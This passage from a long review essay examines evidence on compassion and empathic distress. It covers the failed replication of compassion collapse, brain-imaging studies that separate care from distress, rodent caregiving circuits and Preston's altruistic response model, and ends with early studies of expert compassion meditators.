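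Cameron and Payne call this the most conclusive evidence for their account, but it is weaker than they claim. If people suppress their feelings for large groups, the instruction to be detached should have lowered feelings for the eight children, but the drop was not significant (*p* = .32). Students who let themselves feel were also somewhat less upset about eight children than about one, but not significantly. The ratings of how "upset" students felt may also reflect distress as much as compassion.

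Combining all three experiments, Cameron and Payne found that people felt 0.79 standard deviations less for eight victims than for one in the conditions where the researchers had predicted a collapse. In the other conditions, the difference was close to zero. The 0.79 estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 1.5.

### Testing the collapse in larger samples

Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment online with 1,177 Americans. Slovic, whose explanation was at stake, was a co-author. They used the original pictures, instructions and nine-item compassion scale. The table compares their results with those of the first and third original experiments. Differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. For the third experiment, they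 cover the second half of the minute.

| Experiment and condition | People | Feeling for eight children compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, expecting a request | 61 | 0.28 lower |
| First experiment, not told of a request | 59 | 0.51 higher |
| Third experiment, told to be detached | 54 | 0.60 lower |
| Third experiment, told to feel | 58 | 0.27 lower |
| Hagman and colleagues, both conditions together | 1,177 | 0.28 higher |

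Participants in the replication felt *more* compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been told to expect a request. Expecting a request changed the difference in compassion between eight children and one by about 0.8 standard deviations in the original experiment, but by only about 0.01 in the replication. The replication's sample was large enough to make a true change of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation unlikely. Neither the number of children nor the expected request had a clear effect on hypothetical donations.

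This failure seriously weakens the best-known evidence of self-protection, but it doesn't refute the idea. The instructions barely changed what people expected. About 59% of those who had heard nothing about a donation expected a request anyway, compared with 67% of those who had been told of one. Pictures of suffering children look like charity advertisements, so the experiment may never have removed the intended motive. But sorting people by what they said they expected didn't support the hypothesis either. Those who expected a request reported more compassion, and the number of children had much the same effect on people whether or not they expected one.

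Hagman and colleagues also gave participants a short version of the questionnaire on managing emotions. In an analysis of roughly 440 people, those who managed their emotions well felt more compassion overall but did not respond differently to one child and eight. This result conflicts with Cameron and Payne's second experiment, though the two studies measured feelings in different ways.

The replication is also a problem for Slovic, because the collapse he wanted to explain did not occur. Other results are just as mixed. Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many*, combined 95 samples with 13,259 people in a meta-analysis and found that the number of victims had a negative effect. The samples averaged only about 140 people, so missing studies with disappointing results could have inflated that effect. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual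 victim*, found no difference between appeals showing one victim and appeals showing many. They also point to earlier studies in which stories about individuals produced less support than statistics did for policies to help people in need. In *Compassion for all*, a working paper on real online donations, Meier concludes that people's giving contradicts compassion fade.

The identifiable victim effect has similar problems when researchers measure donations as well as feelings. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, reported five studies with 7,996 participants in total. Participants' feelings depended on how identifiable the victims were, but their donations did not. Showing a victim's photograph and name may therefore move people without increasing how much they give.

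### A fall in compassion or a failure to feel more

The evidence that compassion grows too slowly as victims multiply is stronger than the evidence that it falls. In the replication by Hagman and colleagues, increasing the number of children from one to eight raised compassion by only 0.28 standard deviations. A rating scale exaggerates how slowly compassion grows, because someone who marks 6 out of 7 for one child cannot report eight times as much for eight. Money is a fairer measure, but donations did not clearly rise. Participants imagined having $25 in their wallets, so anyone willing to give most of it to one child could not give much more to eight.

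Most of the decline *per victim* can therefore be explained without active avoidance. A person who feels about as much compassion for eight children together as for one feels about an eighth as much for each, even if she has suppressed nothing. Avoidance would be needed to explain why total compassion sometimes falls, but that fall is hard to reproduce, and the experiments that linked it to self-protection were small. No study so far has measured the effect of avoidance separately from the effect of compassion failing to grow with the number of victims.

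However, a fixed limit on feeling is probably not the whole explanation. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Paradox of Our Collapsing Compassion* describes work in which Daniel Lim and David DeSteno convinced participants that their help would make a tangible difference, and concern no longer faded as victims multiplied. If people could not feel more for a group, that assurance should not have helped. They may have been holding back because caring seemed pointless, which is a different motive from avoiding expense or distress. Cameron and Payne tested for this motive in their first experiment and found no sign of it, but they measured it with only two questions.

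Donors can also take numbers into account without feeling eight times as much. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll asked some people how much they would give to help one person before asking about a group. Answering the first question made their donations more sensitive to the number of people in need.

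## Brain activity in empathic distress and in compassion

Donations rarely show whether the giver felt compassion or distress, because the same appeal can cause both. Brain scans might distinguish them if the two feelings involve different brain systems. Klimecki and Singer argue that compassion relies on different brain circuits from empathy, and they think distress develops from empathy. Most of the evidence therefore compares compassion with sharing someone's pain, and only a few studies have compared compassion with distress itself.

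### What happens when people see pain

Early imaging studies found that watching someone else experience disgust, a taste, a touch or pain activates some of the same brain regions as experiencing it oneself. Singer therefore concludes that the regions involved in empathy depend on the feeling being shared. For suffering, the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex respond most consistently, whether the sufferer is nearby, appears in a video or story, or is only imagined. The meta-analysis *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* combined studies of empathy for pain and for other states and found 36 clusters of activity. The largest were in the anterior insula, the midcingulate cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus, which borders the insula.

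Singer holds that people share the emotional side of another's pain but not the bodily sensation. The meta-analysis complicates this view because it also found activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and other bodily sensations. *A Quantitative Review of Brain Activation Maps* (Kranewitter and Schurz, 2025) likewise found activity in premotor and somatosensory association areas across 73 studies in which people mostly observed or shared others' pain and emotions.

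Brain activity also depends on the kind of suffering. Bruneau (2015) notes that observing or reading about physical pain can activate the regions involved in one's own pain, whereas stories about emotional suffering mostly activate regions involved in thinking about other people's minds. This could mislead researchers who compare compassion with distress. For example, the photographs used by Fabi and colleagues evoked mainly compassion for bereaved people but mainly distress in response to people with chest pain. Brain scans of people viewing these photographs might therefore have shown a difference between responses to grief and bodily pain rather than between compassion and distress.

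Activity in the pain-empathy regions also doesn't measure distress. These regions should be active both in a nurse who calmly shares some of a boy's pain and in one who is desperate to leave.

### Compassion and the reward regions

In *Compassionate attitude towards others' suffering activates the mesolimbic neural system*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2009) tested whether compassion involves brain regions linked to reward. They scanned 21 healthy volunteers who looked at sad and neutral faces with either a compassionate or a neutral attitude. A compassionate attitude toward sad faces produced more activity in the dopamine-producing part of the midbrain, in the striatum, and in the gyrus rectus, a strip along the inner edge of the orbitofrontal cortex.

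Novak, Malinakova and colleagues (2022), in *Neural correlates of compassion*, reviewed 35 studies, including this one. The table shows what the reviewers recorded for five early experiments, by groups led by Jorge Moll, Mary Helen Immordino-Yang, Ji-Woong Kim and Emiliana Simon-Thomas, and by Engen and Singer.

| Experiment | People | What evoked compassion | Activity in the insula or cingulate | Activity in the midbrain, striatum or nearby reward regions |
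|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moll, 2007 | 12 | Short written scenarios | Left anterior cingulate | Left ventral pallidum |
| Immordino-Yang, 2009 | 13 | True life stories | Both insulae, left cingulate | Midbrain |
| Kim, 2009 | 21 | Sad faces | Both insulae, right anterior cingulate | Midbrain, caudate, putamen, gyrus rectus |
| Simon-Thomas, 2012 | 16 | Pictures of harm and suffering | None | None |
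| Engen and Singer, 2015 | 15 | Film clips, watched by experienced meditators | Left insula, anterior cingulate | Caudate, putamen, medial orbitofrontal cortex |

Four of the five experiments found activity in or near reward regions, which supports the idea that compassion involves them. But the same four also found activity in the insula or the cingulate, so the experiments did not isolate a separate system for compassion, if one exists.

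A much larger study by Kanske and colleagues (2015) offers better support. They scanned 178 people who were watching videos of someone telling a story. Emotional videos activated the pain-empathy regions more than neutral ones did. According to Novak and colleagues' summary, compassion ratings for the sad stories varied with activity in the ventral striatum, the caudate and the midbrain, among other areas, but not in the insula. Seeing someone upset and feeling more compassion were therefore associated with partly different patterns of brain activity in the same task. The summary doesn't include a corresponding pattern for distress.

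Researchers have also scanned physicians while they met patients face to face. In *Reward and empathy in the treating clinician*, physicians whose patients rated them as more empathic showed, during treatment, more activity in medial prefrontal areas, including the medial orbitofrontal cortex. The ratings were unrelated to activity in the pain-empathy regions. The result fits Singer's account, though the group was small and a good consultation depends on more than compassion.

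### Predicting care and distress from the same scans

*Empathic Care and Distress* (Ashar, 2017) made a more direct comparison, because participants rated both feelings. Sixty-six adults listened in a scanner to 24 true stories of hardship, including one about a young drug addict who finds help at a boarding school and later helps others recover. Participants then heard the stories again outside the scanner and rated how much care and distress they felt as each story unfolded (Medical Xpress, *Brain imaging reveals neural roots of caring*, 2017). Ashar defined care as a warm desire to affiliate, which is close to compassion but doesn't explicitly include the wish to relieve suffering.

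The team used the scans and ratings to build a brain marker for each feeling. A marker of this kind typically gives a weight to each small cube of brain tissue in the scan. To predict how much care someone feels, a computer multiplies the activity in each cube by its weight and adds the results:

predicted care = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*n*</sub>*a*<sub>*n*</sub>

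Here *a* is the activity in a cube, *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. The computer chooses weights that make the predictions match the ratings. With thousands of cubes and only 66 people, it could easily find weights that fit chance patterns in the data, so the team tested the markers on people whose scans were not used to build them. The two markers' predictions correlated with these people's ratings at .59 and .63, which corresponds to about 35% and 40% of the variation in the ratings.

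These are strong results for brain imaging, but they don't by themselves show that the feelings are separate. If care and distress both rise at the saddest point of a story, a marker of general emotional intensity would predict both. All participants apparently heard the same 24 stories, so a marker that works for new people may partly reflect what the stories describe and might do worse with new stories.

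Two further results address the problem of general intensity. Care was more closely associated with the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, and distress with premotor and somatosensory areas. The team also asked 200 other adults to rate the stories for more basic feelings. The distress marker tracked negative feelings such as sadness, anger, fear and disgust, while the care marker tracked a mixture of happy and sad feelings. Both markers therefore tracked sadness, and Ashar described care to Medical Xpress as "a blend of both warmth and distress."

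The findings for care match those of Kim and Kanske, but the findings for distress fit Singer's account less well. The anterior insula and anterior midcingulate cortex were not among the regions more strongly associated with distress than with care, although one would expect them to be if distress were simply a more intense form of sharing another's pain.

Participants could also donate part of their payment. Both markers predicted how much they gave from trial to trial, and Medical Xpress reports that both feelings made donations more likely. *Toward a Neuroscience of Compassion* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and Wager, 2016) describes an earlier, unpublished experiment with a similar result. Ratings of tenderness, distress, blame, likability, similarity and the person's need together explained 41% of the variation in each participant's donations. Tenderness and distress each predicted donations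 even after the researchers controlled for the other ratings.

These results are evidence against the claim that distress generally makes people withdraw. But the published accounts don't mention an easy way for participants to avoid the stories, so distressed listeners may have donated to feel better, as Batson would expect of people who can't get away.

### Compassion also activates the insula

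Novak and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 16 imaging studies in which people felt compassion during the scan. Its largest peaks were in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate, the inferior frontal gyrus and the periaqueductal gray, a small area in the midbrain. The insula and the inferior frontal gyrus are also among the regions most often active in studies of empathy. The orbitofrontal cortex did not appear in the results, possibly because few of the studies used loving-kindness meditation.

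Novak and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their review of a wider set of studies, which also covered brain structure and brain damage. The studies associated compassion with 98 brain locations, most often the left insula. The review also found that people with less compassion tended to have less activity or less gray matter in reward-related areas.

Separate systems could still produce part of the overlap. People have to see suffering before they can feel compassion for it, so comparing pictures of suffering with neutral pictures would reveal empathy and compassion together. Novak and colleagues add that most researchers didn't tell participants whether to empathize or to generate compassion, so some may have done one when the researchers meant to study the other. Neither explanation accounts for the results from Kim or from Engen and Singer. Both studies compared compassion with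 another attitude toward the same kind of suffering and still found more activity in the insula during compassion.

Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and Wager instead propose that compassion needs several networks at once. In their model, the insula and the cingulate support the immediate feeling, and another network helps the onlooker work out what the sufferer thinks and needs. A third, centered on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, combines this information into a judgment of what the suffering means to the onlooker, who may decide that "this poor woman needs my help" or that she deserves her troubles. The model predicts that compassion should be rare in people who feel nothing at the sight of suffering. It fits the overlap better than a model with two independent pathways does, but it is flexible enough to fit many other results.

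### Why an active region doesn't identify a feeling

Activity in a brain region is strong evidence of a feeling only if the region is active much less often during other feelings. Suppose, as an invented example, that half the people scanned were distressed and half were compassionate, and that the insula was active in 80% of the distressed people and 70% of the compassionate people. The chance that someone with an active insula was distressed would be 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%, barely higher than the 50% chance without a scan.

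The insula is active in many situations. Kranewitter and Schurz compared their map for empathy with a map based on 64 studies of social interaction, such as bargaining games and dating tasks. Those studies excluded tasks that explicitly asked people to empathize, yet both maps included the insula on each side of the brain. In Morelli and Lieberman (2013), *The role of automaticity and attention in neural processes underlying empathy*, 32 people saw others in happy, sad and anxious situations. The lower part of the anterior insula was active whether participants watched naturally, tried to empathize or did a distracting task.

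Activity in reward regions is no better a sign of compassion. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and Wager point out that the striatum is active both when people feel compassion and when they enjoy someone else's misfortune. A nurse who pitied the boy and a bully who enjoyed his screams might therefore both have a more active striatum.

Small samples make maps of brain activity unreliable. Suppose compassion raises activity in some region by half a standard deviation, and researchers accept a result only if it would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. They would detect the effect about 8% of the time with 16 participants, compared with nearly 80% with 66. With 16 participants, the measured effect would have to be at least 0.93 standard deviations to pass the threshold, almost twice its true size. If two identical studies each had 16 participants, there would be a 15% chance that only one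 detected the effect and a less than 1% chance that both did.

When one small study finds activity in the striatum during compassion and another small study doesn't find it during empathy, the two states may not actually differ there. False positives are also a risk. A scan may contain 100,000 small cubes, called voxels, and testing each one at a threshold of p < 0.001 would produce about 100 positive results by chance alone, so researchers usually apply further corrections.

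Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex is hard to measure because the region lies close to air-filled spaces in the skull, which distort the magnetic field and weaken the signal. Novak and colleagues reported that only two of the studies they reviewed corrected for this, so the others may have missed activity there.

### Trait distress and the structure of the brain

Researchers can also look for evidence in brain structure, which they can measure without evoking any feeling. In *Brain Structural and Functional Substrates of Personal Distress in Empathy*, Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2018) scanned 53 Chinese students who had filled in Davis's personal distress scale. Students with higher scores had less gray matter in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds.

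Luo and colleagues then measured which regions' activity rose and fell with this region's while the students rested. In more easily distressed students, the region was more closely coupled with the posterior insula, which processes signals from one's own body, and less closely coupled with the anterior midcingulate cortex and areas that help regulate emotion. The researchers suggest that distressed people have trouble telling others' feelings from their own, as Singer's account of distress would predict.

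That interpretation goes well beyond the data. The students saw nobody suffer, and no task tested their self-other distinction. The scale mostly measures composure in tense situations, so the smaller region might reflect general anxiety. Since Luo and colleagues did not report compassion scores, their results can't show whether the two traits have different structural correlates. They also cite an earlier study in which people with higher distress scores had more gray matter in the insula, but they found no region that was larger in the more distressed students in their own sample.

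Structural brain studies of compassion have also had mixed results. In Novak and colleagues' review, some studies found that more compassionate people had more gray matter in the insula, while a study of 94 people found no relation between compassion and the insula's thickness.

### Activity, patterns and causes

"Separate systems" can mean that compassion and distress differ in the average activity of certain brain regions. Reasonable evidence supports this, mainly Ashar's comparison and, less directly, the scans of 178 people by Kanske and colleagues. The difference is one of degree. The ventral striatum and medial orbitofrontal cortex are more strongly associated with care than with distress, but they aren't necessarily inactive in distress. In unpublished data described by Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and Wager, both tenderness and distress were associated with more activity in the ventromedial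 prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the medial orbitofrontal cortex.

The two feelings could also produce different patterns of activity within a region they share, even if its average activity is the same for both. In this invented example, the region consists of only two cubes.

| | Cube A | Cube B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Distress | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Comparing averages would show no difference, but subtracting cube B from cube A gives 2 for compassion and −2 for distress. Real brain regions may work this way. Arabs and Jewish Israelis reported less compassion for members of the opposing group than for their own, yet Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and Wager note that average activity in several relevant regions did not differ. Something else in the brain must have differed, though not necessarily the pattern within those regions.

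Ashar's markers make such patterns more plausible but don't establish them, because the markers drew on activity across the brain and could have relied on differences between regions rather than within them. Newer studies of patterns within the insula and cingulate have mostly addressed other questions. The 2026 trial by Dressel and colleagues, *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses*, found that trait compassion was related to pattern similarity during pain in a small part of the dorsal anterior cingulate. This suggests that patterns in a pain-empathy region carry information about compassion, but the comparison did not include distress.

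The strongest claim is that different brain systems *cause* the two feelings, so that changing one system would change compassion and leave distress alone. A scan can't establish this, because a region may be active as a result of a feeling rather than as its cause. The best causal evidence concerns empathy. The Association for Psychological Science's *'I Feel Your Pain'* describes work by Claus Lamm in which people who took a fake painkiller showed less activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex, both when they were in pain and when someone else was. In a further experiment, naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid system, reversed the placebo's effect on ratings of both kinds of pain. The system that controls a person's own pain therefore seems to affect empathy for pain as well, but the ratings did not distinguish distress from compassion.

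Brain damage provides a more direct test of compassion. Novak and colleagues found five studies of patients, three of which linked lower trait compassion to damage or tissue loss in the left insula. Two linked it to the caudate and the left putamen, parts of the striatum. If the insula produced only distress, damage to it should not reduce compassion. Novak and colleagues think such studies allow causal conclusions, but many of the patients had dementia, which damages several regions at once and can change a person's whole character. A study of 166 people found no relation between trait compassion and damage to the anterior insula or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

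Researchers have also temporarily disrupted the right middle temporal gyrus in an experiment with 34 healthy people. They found no effect on compassion, but that region is not central to either side's account. Training experiments change compassion itself, but in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, the medial orbitofrontal response rose relative to one control group and not relative to a placebo group.

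None of these studies shows that separate brain systems cause compassion and distress. To show that, researchers would have to find that disrupting one region reduces compassion without changing distress, and that disrupting another reduces distress without changing compassion.

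## The caregiving system as a source of compassion

A baby's cry is unpleasant. Passengers on a train may change seats to get away from it, but the baby's parents move closer. Several researchers think compassion depends on the brain system that makes parents do this, extended from their own children to friends and strangers. If they are right, signs of distress can directly trigger a motive to approach, and an onlooker doesn't have to turn shared pain into concern first.

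Parental care is not always an attempt to stop a baby's crying, because animals also seek out young that they could ignore. A parent who went to a crying baby only to stop the noise would be acting from empathic distress in a situation that is hard to leave, and this would not require a caregiving system. In an experiment that W. E. Wilsoncroft published in 1969, mother rats could press a bar to make a pup slide down a chute. They carried the pup to the nest and went back to press for more, in some cases hundreds of times, which a desire for quiet would not explain.

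### How pups become attractive

Rats and mice that have never had young often avoid pups or attack them. After giving birth, a female retrieves, licks and nurses pups. The pups smell and sound the same as before, so the change must be in the adult.

The center of the circuit is the medial preoptic area, a small region at the front of the hypothalamus. The hormones of pregnancy and birth, including estrogen, progesterone, prolactin and oxytocin, prepare it to respond to pups. It then signals to the ventral tegmental area, whose cells release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. In the neuroscientist Michael Numan's model, the accumbens normally inhibits the ventral pallidum, which helps the mother approach a pup she smells or hears. Dopamine weakens that inhibition, so the mother moves toward the pup. In a female these hormones haven't prepared, the smell and sound of a pup mainly activate a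 different pathway, through the amygdala and other parts of the hypothalamus, and she backs away.

Oxytocin, which starts labor and releases milk, also acts on this circuit. Klimecki and Singer associate care and affiliation mostly with oxytocin and opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, and they associate reward in general with dopamine. In one common interpretation, dopamine makes a parent seek the baby and opioids make holding it pleasant, though the two systems interact.

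Experiments that switch cells on and off provide the strongest evidence for the preoptic area's role. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons in this area that contain the signaling molecule galanin. Virgin male mice normally kill pups, but when the researchers activated these neurons, the males groomed them, Scientific American reports. *A prolactin-receptive neural circuit drives maternal interactions with pups in mice* (2026) traced a prolactin-sensitive pathway from the preoptic area to the ventral tegmental area and found it active when mothers interacted with their pups.

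The change can also happen without pregnancy. Buchanan and Preston (2014) note in *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* that virgin females, and even males, can come to approach pups after getting used to them. Experience seems to matter in people too. *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences* compared 89 first-time parents, including mothers who were the main caregivers, fathers who helped them, and gay fathers raising infants without a mother. As its title indicates, fathers' brain responses depended on their experience of caring for their children.

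### Preston's altruistic response model

Stephanie Preston, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, extended this account to strangers. Her altruistic response model holds that people feel an urge to help when someone's situation resembles that of a helpless infant in danger. The urge prepares the body to move, much as a mother rat prepares to fetch a pup that has rolled out of the nest. The model predicts that whether people help depends on several features of the situation, as the following invented example illustrates.

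| | Help is more likely | Help is less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in trouble | A toddler has fallen into a pond | A strong adult has fallen in |
| When help is needed | The toddler is going under | The pond needs a fence by summer |
| What the onlooker can do | She knows how to swim | She has never learned |
| What she risks | The water is shallow | The pond is deep and icy |

The third row distinguishes the model from Batson's account, which concerns what an onlooker wants, not what she knows how to do. In Preston's view, someone may care about the victim and still do nothing because no response comes to mind. The nurse who told Aydın and colleagues that she froze early in her career may have done so more from lack of practice than from lack of compassion.

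Under the model, stress can also increase helping. In one experiment that Buchanan and Preston review, men who had just taken a stressful public-speaking test trusted and shared more than other men. In another, stress did not make people more selfish on average, but those whose cortisol rose most made more selfish decisions. Buchanan and Preston had also measured cortisol in people who watched a speaker take the stress test. The observers' cortisol rose in proportion to the speaker's, and more in those with higher empathy scores. The observers had no way to help the speaker, so the experiment can't show whether catching someone's stress makes an observer more useful to that person.

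In *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, Vickers, Seidler and colleagues, including Preston (2023), tested the model with 48 charity descriptions. For one cause, helping people whose boat had capsized, different versions described jumping in to save them, warming them afterwards, or making rescue harnesses or buying blankets in advance. On each trial, participants earned between five and nine tokens, which they could keep as cash or donate. Twenty-nine people did this in a brain scanner and 117 in an ordinary laboratory.

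People gave 69.2% of their tokens to charities for babies and children and 56.4% to charities for adults. They also gave more when the help seemed more immediate, by about 0.6 percentage points for each point on a seven-point scale. Moving from the bottom of that scale to the top would add less than 4 percentage points, compared with almost 13 for the victim's age. The main behavioral result therefore supports the prediction about the young much more than the prediction about urgency.

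The experiment doesn't show that a caregiving system was responsible, though. Immediacy widened the gap between children and adults only for nurturing kinds of help, and this pattern disappeared once the researchers controlled for how important or how moving people found each charity. Participants may simply believe children deserve more help. They also didn't see any of the children's charities as heroic, so the experiment couldn't properly test heroic rescues of children.

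The scans were meant to detect readiness to act. Participants also imagined grabbing objects and pulling them closer, which let the researchers locate brain areas involved in fetching something. The more strongly people showed the predicted pattern of giving, the more active some of these areas were while they were only reading about the charities. The researchers reported no such relation in the ventral striatum or the subgenual cortex, which an earlier study had linked to donating. The results offer some support for the motor part of the model and none for the reward part, but neither result is secure because the study had only 29 participants and used lenient statistical thresholds.

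### Comforting adults: care or contagion?

Weizhe Hong's team tested the central claim more directly by disrupting the parental circuit in mice and observing whether adults still comforted each other, in a 2026 study described in UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults, and general sociability did not explain the link. When the team silenced preoptic neurons that had been active during contact with pups, the mice comforted stressed adults less. A pathway from the preoptic area to the dopamine system could increase or decrease both behaviors, and both released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

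The silencing experiment shows that caring for pups and comforting adults share neurons in mice. It doesn't show that comforting adults evolved from caring for pups, since a circuit for gentle touch could serve both even if neither came first.

Other work suggests that contagion helps start the comforting. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, injected a painful component of bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where the mouse could not lick itself. Its cagemate then groomed it and licked the injured spot. The cagemate did this less if the researchers had numbed the injection site, or if they had given the cagemate a drug that blocks an early step in the stress response. Shared stress therefore seems to have driven the care.

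In a separate test, the mice could have kept their distance but chose to spend more time near a cagemate in pain than near an unharmed one. Mice bred without a certain receptor for vasopressin, a hormone closely related to oxytocin, caught less of their cagemate's stress but avoided the cagemate. If catching stress drove animals away, these mice should have been the most willing to stay, so a simple contrast between contagion that repels and compassion that attracts can't explain these findings.

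The grooming mouse's motive is less clear, because it may groom its cagemate to calm itself. The more a mouse groomed, the lower its own stress hormone was afterwards, and mice that could see the sufferer but not touch it had higher levels. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, mention that rodents that free trapped companions may likewise only want the alarming signals to stop. Even a mouse that chooses to be near the sufferer may be trying to calm itself, if touching the sufferer is the quickest way to feel better.

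Geng and colleagues also used light to activate the amygdala neurons that respond to vasopressin. The mice then groomed cagemates that were not in pain, and made licking movements when they were alone. So at least part of this circuit produces the movements of care even when no other mouse needs it. The pathway starts in a different part of the hypothalamus from the one Hong's team studied, although both pathways lead to the ventral tegmental area. Mice may have more than one pathway for comforting each other, and perhaps only one comes from parenting.

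### Babies, partners and mothers

The human evidence comes mostly from brain scans, because researchers can't silence preoptic neurons in human volunteers. Klimecki and Singer describe two early studies, by Andreas Bartels and Semir Zeki, of people looking at pictures of their romantic partner or their own baby. Both kinds of picture activated the middle insula, the dorsal anterior cingulate and the striatum. A similar set of regions responded when people directed "unconditional love" at pictures of people with intellectual disabilities. Klimecki and Singer suggest that compassion may involve a closeness like that of love, which fits the scans of people feeling compassion for strangers. But the babies in the pictures weren't suffering, so the studies don't show how people respond when someone they love is in distress.

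*A Scientometric Review of Infant Cry and Caregiver Responsiveness* reports that when parents respond to infants, activity occurs in the anterior insula, in reward regions such as the ventral striatum and medial orbitofrontal cortex, in areas that prepare movements, and in prefrontal areas that regulate emotion. Parents can apparently approach a baby while still sharing its feelings.

Supporting an adult may use some of the same brain regions as parental care. Tristen Inagaki and Naomi Eisenberger scanned women whose boyfriends stood beside the scanner and received painful shocks. The ventral striatum and the septal area, which contributes to maternal behavior in other mammals, were more active when a woman held her partner's arm during the shocks than in the control conditions. She could comfort him but not stop his pain, so the activity can't simply reflect relief that the pain was over,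 though it may reflect the pleasure of being useful.

Helping may also calm the helper. Ho, Konrath and colleagues (2014), in *Empathy and stress related neural responses in maternal decision making*, cite an experiment in which cortisol levels fell in people who supported a stressed partner. In another, people giving a job-interview speech produced less cortisol if asked to think about how they could help others in the job. *How helping others helps us* adds that people who help others tend to be in better moods and live longer, although healthy, cheerful people probably also find it easier to help.

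Ho and colleagues scanned 14 mothers while they made simple decisions about children. A mother saw a photograph of her own child or an unfamiliar one, learned that the child was hungry or thirsty, and pressed a button for food or water. Four seconds later she saw the child looking happy or unhappy. The computer chose the reaction at random, so even the right choice could leave the child unhappy.

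Mothers with higher trait distress responded more strongly to unhappy faces, compared with happy ones, in the left amygdala and in the hypothalamus, which starts the hormonal stress response. Mothers with higher trait compassion responded more strongly in an area that prepares movements and in part of the prefrontal cortex. The abstract also mentions the ventral striatum, which would matter most for the caregiving hypothesis, but the detailed results do not include it.

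These differences would fit a contrast between a stress response and a readiness to act, but the task didn't stress the mothers. Their cortisol was lower after the task than before it (0.15 against 0.21 micrograms per deciliter), and the change was unrelated to trait distress. Trait distress did predict a larger cortisol response (*r* = .48) in an earlier session, when 33 women prepared a speech about why they were good friends. But nobody was suffering in that session, so the result mainly confirms that the scale measures composure under pressure. Trait compassion was unrelated to cortisol in that session (*r* = −.02). In the scanner, the more compassionate mothers made slightly more mistakes when choosing between food and water.

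### Is it care, or just reward?

Klimecki and Singer acknowledge that the regions that respond to babies and partners overlap with the general reward regions, so activity in a parent's striatum may show only that she values her child. But Wang, Zhang and Jia (2019) combined earlier imaging studies to test for this overlap and concluded that the systems are separate (*Separate Neural Systems Value Prosocial Behaviors and Reward*).

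If the caregiving and reward systems are separate, it isn't clear why activity in ordinary reward regions should indicate care. Some overlap is expected in rodents, though, because the preoptic area, which makes the circuit specifically parental, acts through the general dopamine system. This area is so small that ordinary scans can hardly isolate it. A more informative study would show the same people their own baby, a suffering stranger and a cash prize, and test whether their responses to the baby and the stranger resemble each other more than either resembles their response to the cash.

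Klimecki and Singer suggest that care may differ chemically from other rewards because it relies more on oxytocin and opioids. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* describes some human evidence for oxytocin's role. A nasal spray of the hormone changes how the amygdala and striatum respond to infants and makes women more responsive to crying. But results with nasal oxytocin have often failed to replicate. In 2020, Carolyn Declerck and colleagues tested the best-known early finding, that oxytocin makes people more trusting, in a much larger, preregistered experiment and found no overall effect.

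The animal evidence is mixed as well. Geng and colleagues found that mice born without oxytocin groomed cagemates in pain as much as normal mice did. *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* points out that oxytocin promotes approach when it acts on the medial amygdala but avoidance when it acts on some other brain regions. Oxytocin may help parents bond with their babies even if it isn't the chemical that makes people compassionate.

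### Whom a caregiving system leaves out

Parents don't care for all children equally. A mother mouse nursing her pups will attack an unfamiliar adult that comes near the nest. Schaller (2018) connects the motivation to care for children with risk aversion, prejudice and moral judgment in people. In *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis of prosocial behavior*, Berendzen (2023) proposes a wider foundation for kindness that includes bonds with partners and groups, but these bonds are selective too. The mice that Geng and colleagues studied, for example, were comforting cagemates, not strangers.

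Buchanan and Preston reply that the system no longer depends on its original purpose. Once it exists, the right signals can activate it for an unrelated adult, and people do run into burning buildings for strangers. This is plausible, but the signals are still those of a helpless infant. A caregiving system could explain why a nurse feels drawn to a burned boy who is not her son, but we would then also expect her to feel less for an old man with the same burns, even though he needs her just as much.

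## Training people first in empathy and then in compassion

People who practice compassion meditation try to extend the care a parent feels for a child to people who would not normally receive it. They begin by picturing someone they love and silently wishing that person well. Then they direct the same wishes to themselves, to strangers, to someone they find difficult, and finally to everyone. If the practice works, researchers can use it to increase compassion and see how that affects distress.

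### Expert meditators

Neuroscientists first studied expert meditators, an approach Singer compares with studying musicians or taxi drivers to see what thousands of hours of practice do to the brain. Lutz and colleagues scanned 15 Buddhist meditators with more than 10,000 hours of practice each, and 15 novices who had received instructions a week earlier. Both groups alternated between resting and meditating on compassion while they heard a woman in distress, a baby laughing or background noise from a restaurant.

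Meditation increased the right insula's response to distress, relative to laughter, more in the experts than in the novices, but this difference was barely significant (*t* = 2.1). In both groups, the insula also responded more during meditation periods that participants rated as good. Lutz and colleagues gave participants no task that measured behavior, because the meditators said a task would disrupt their practice. The experts may also have differed from the novices before they began meditating.

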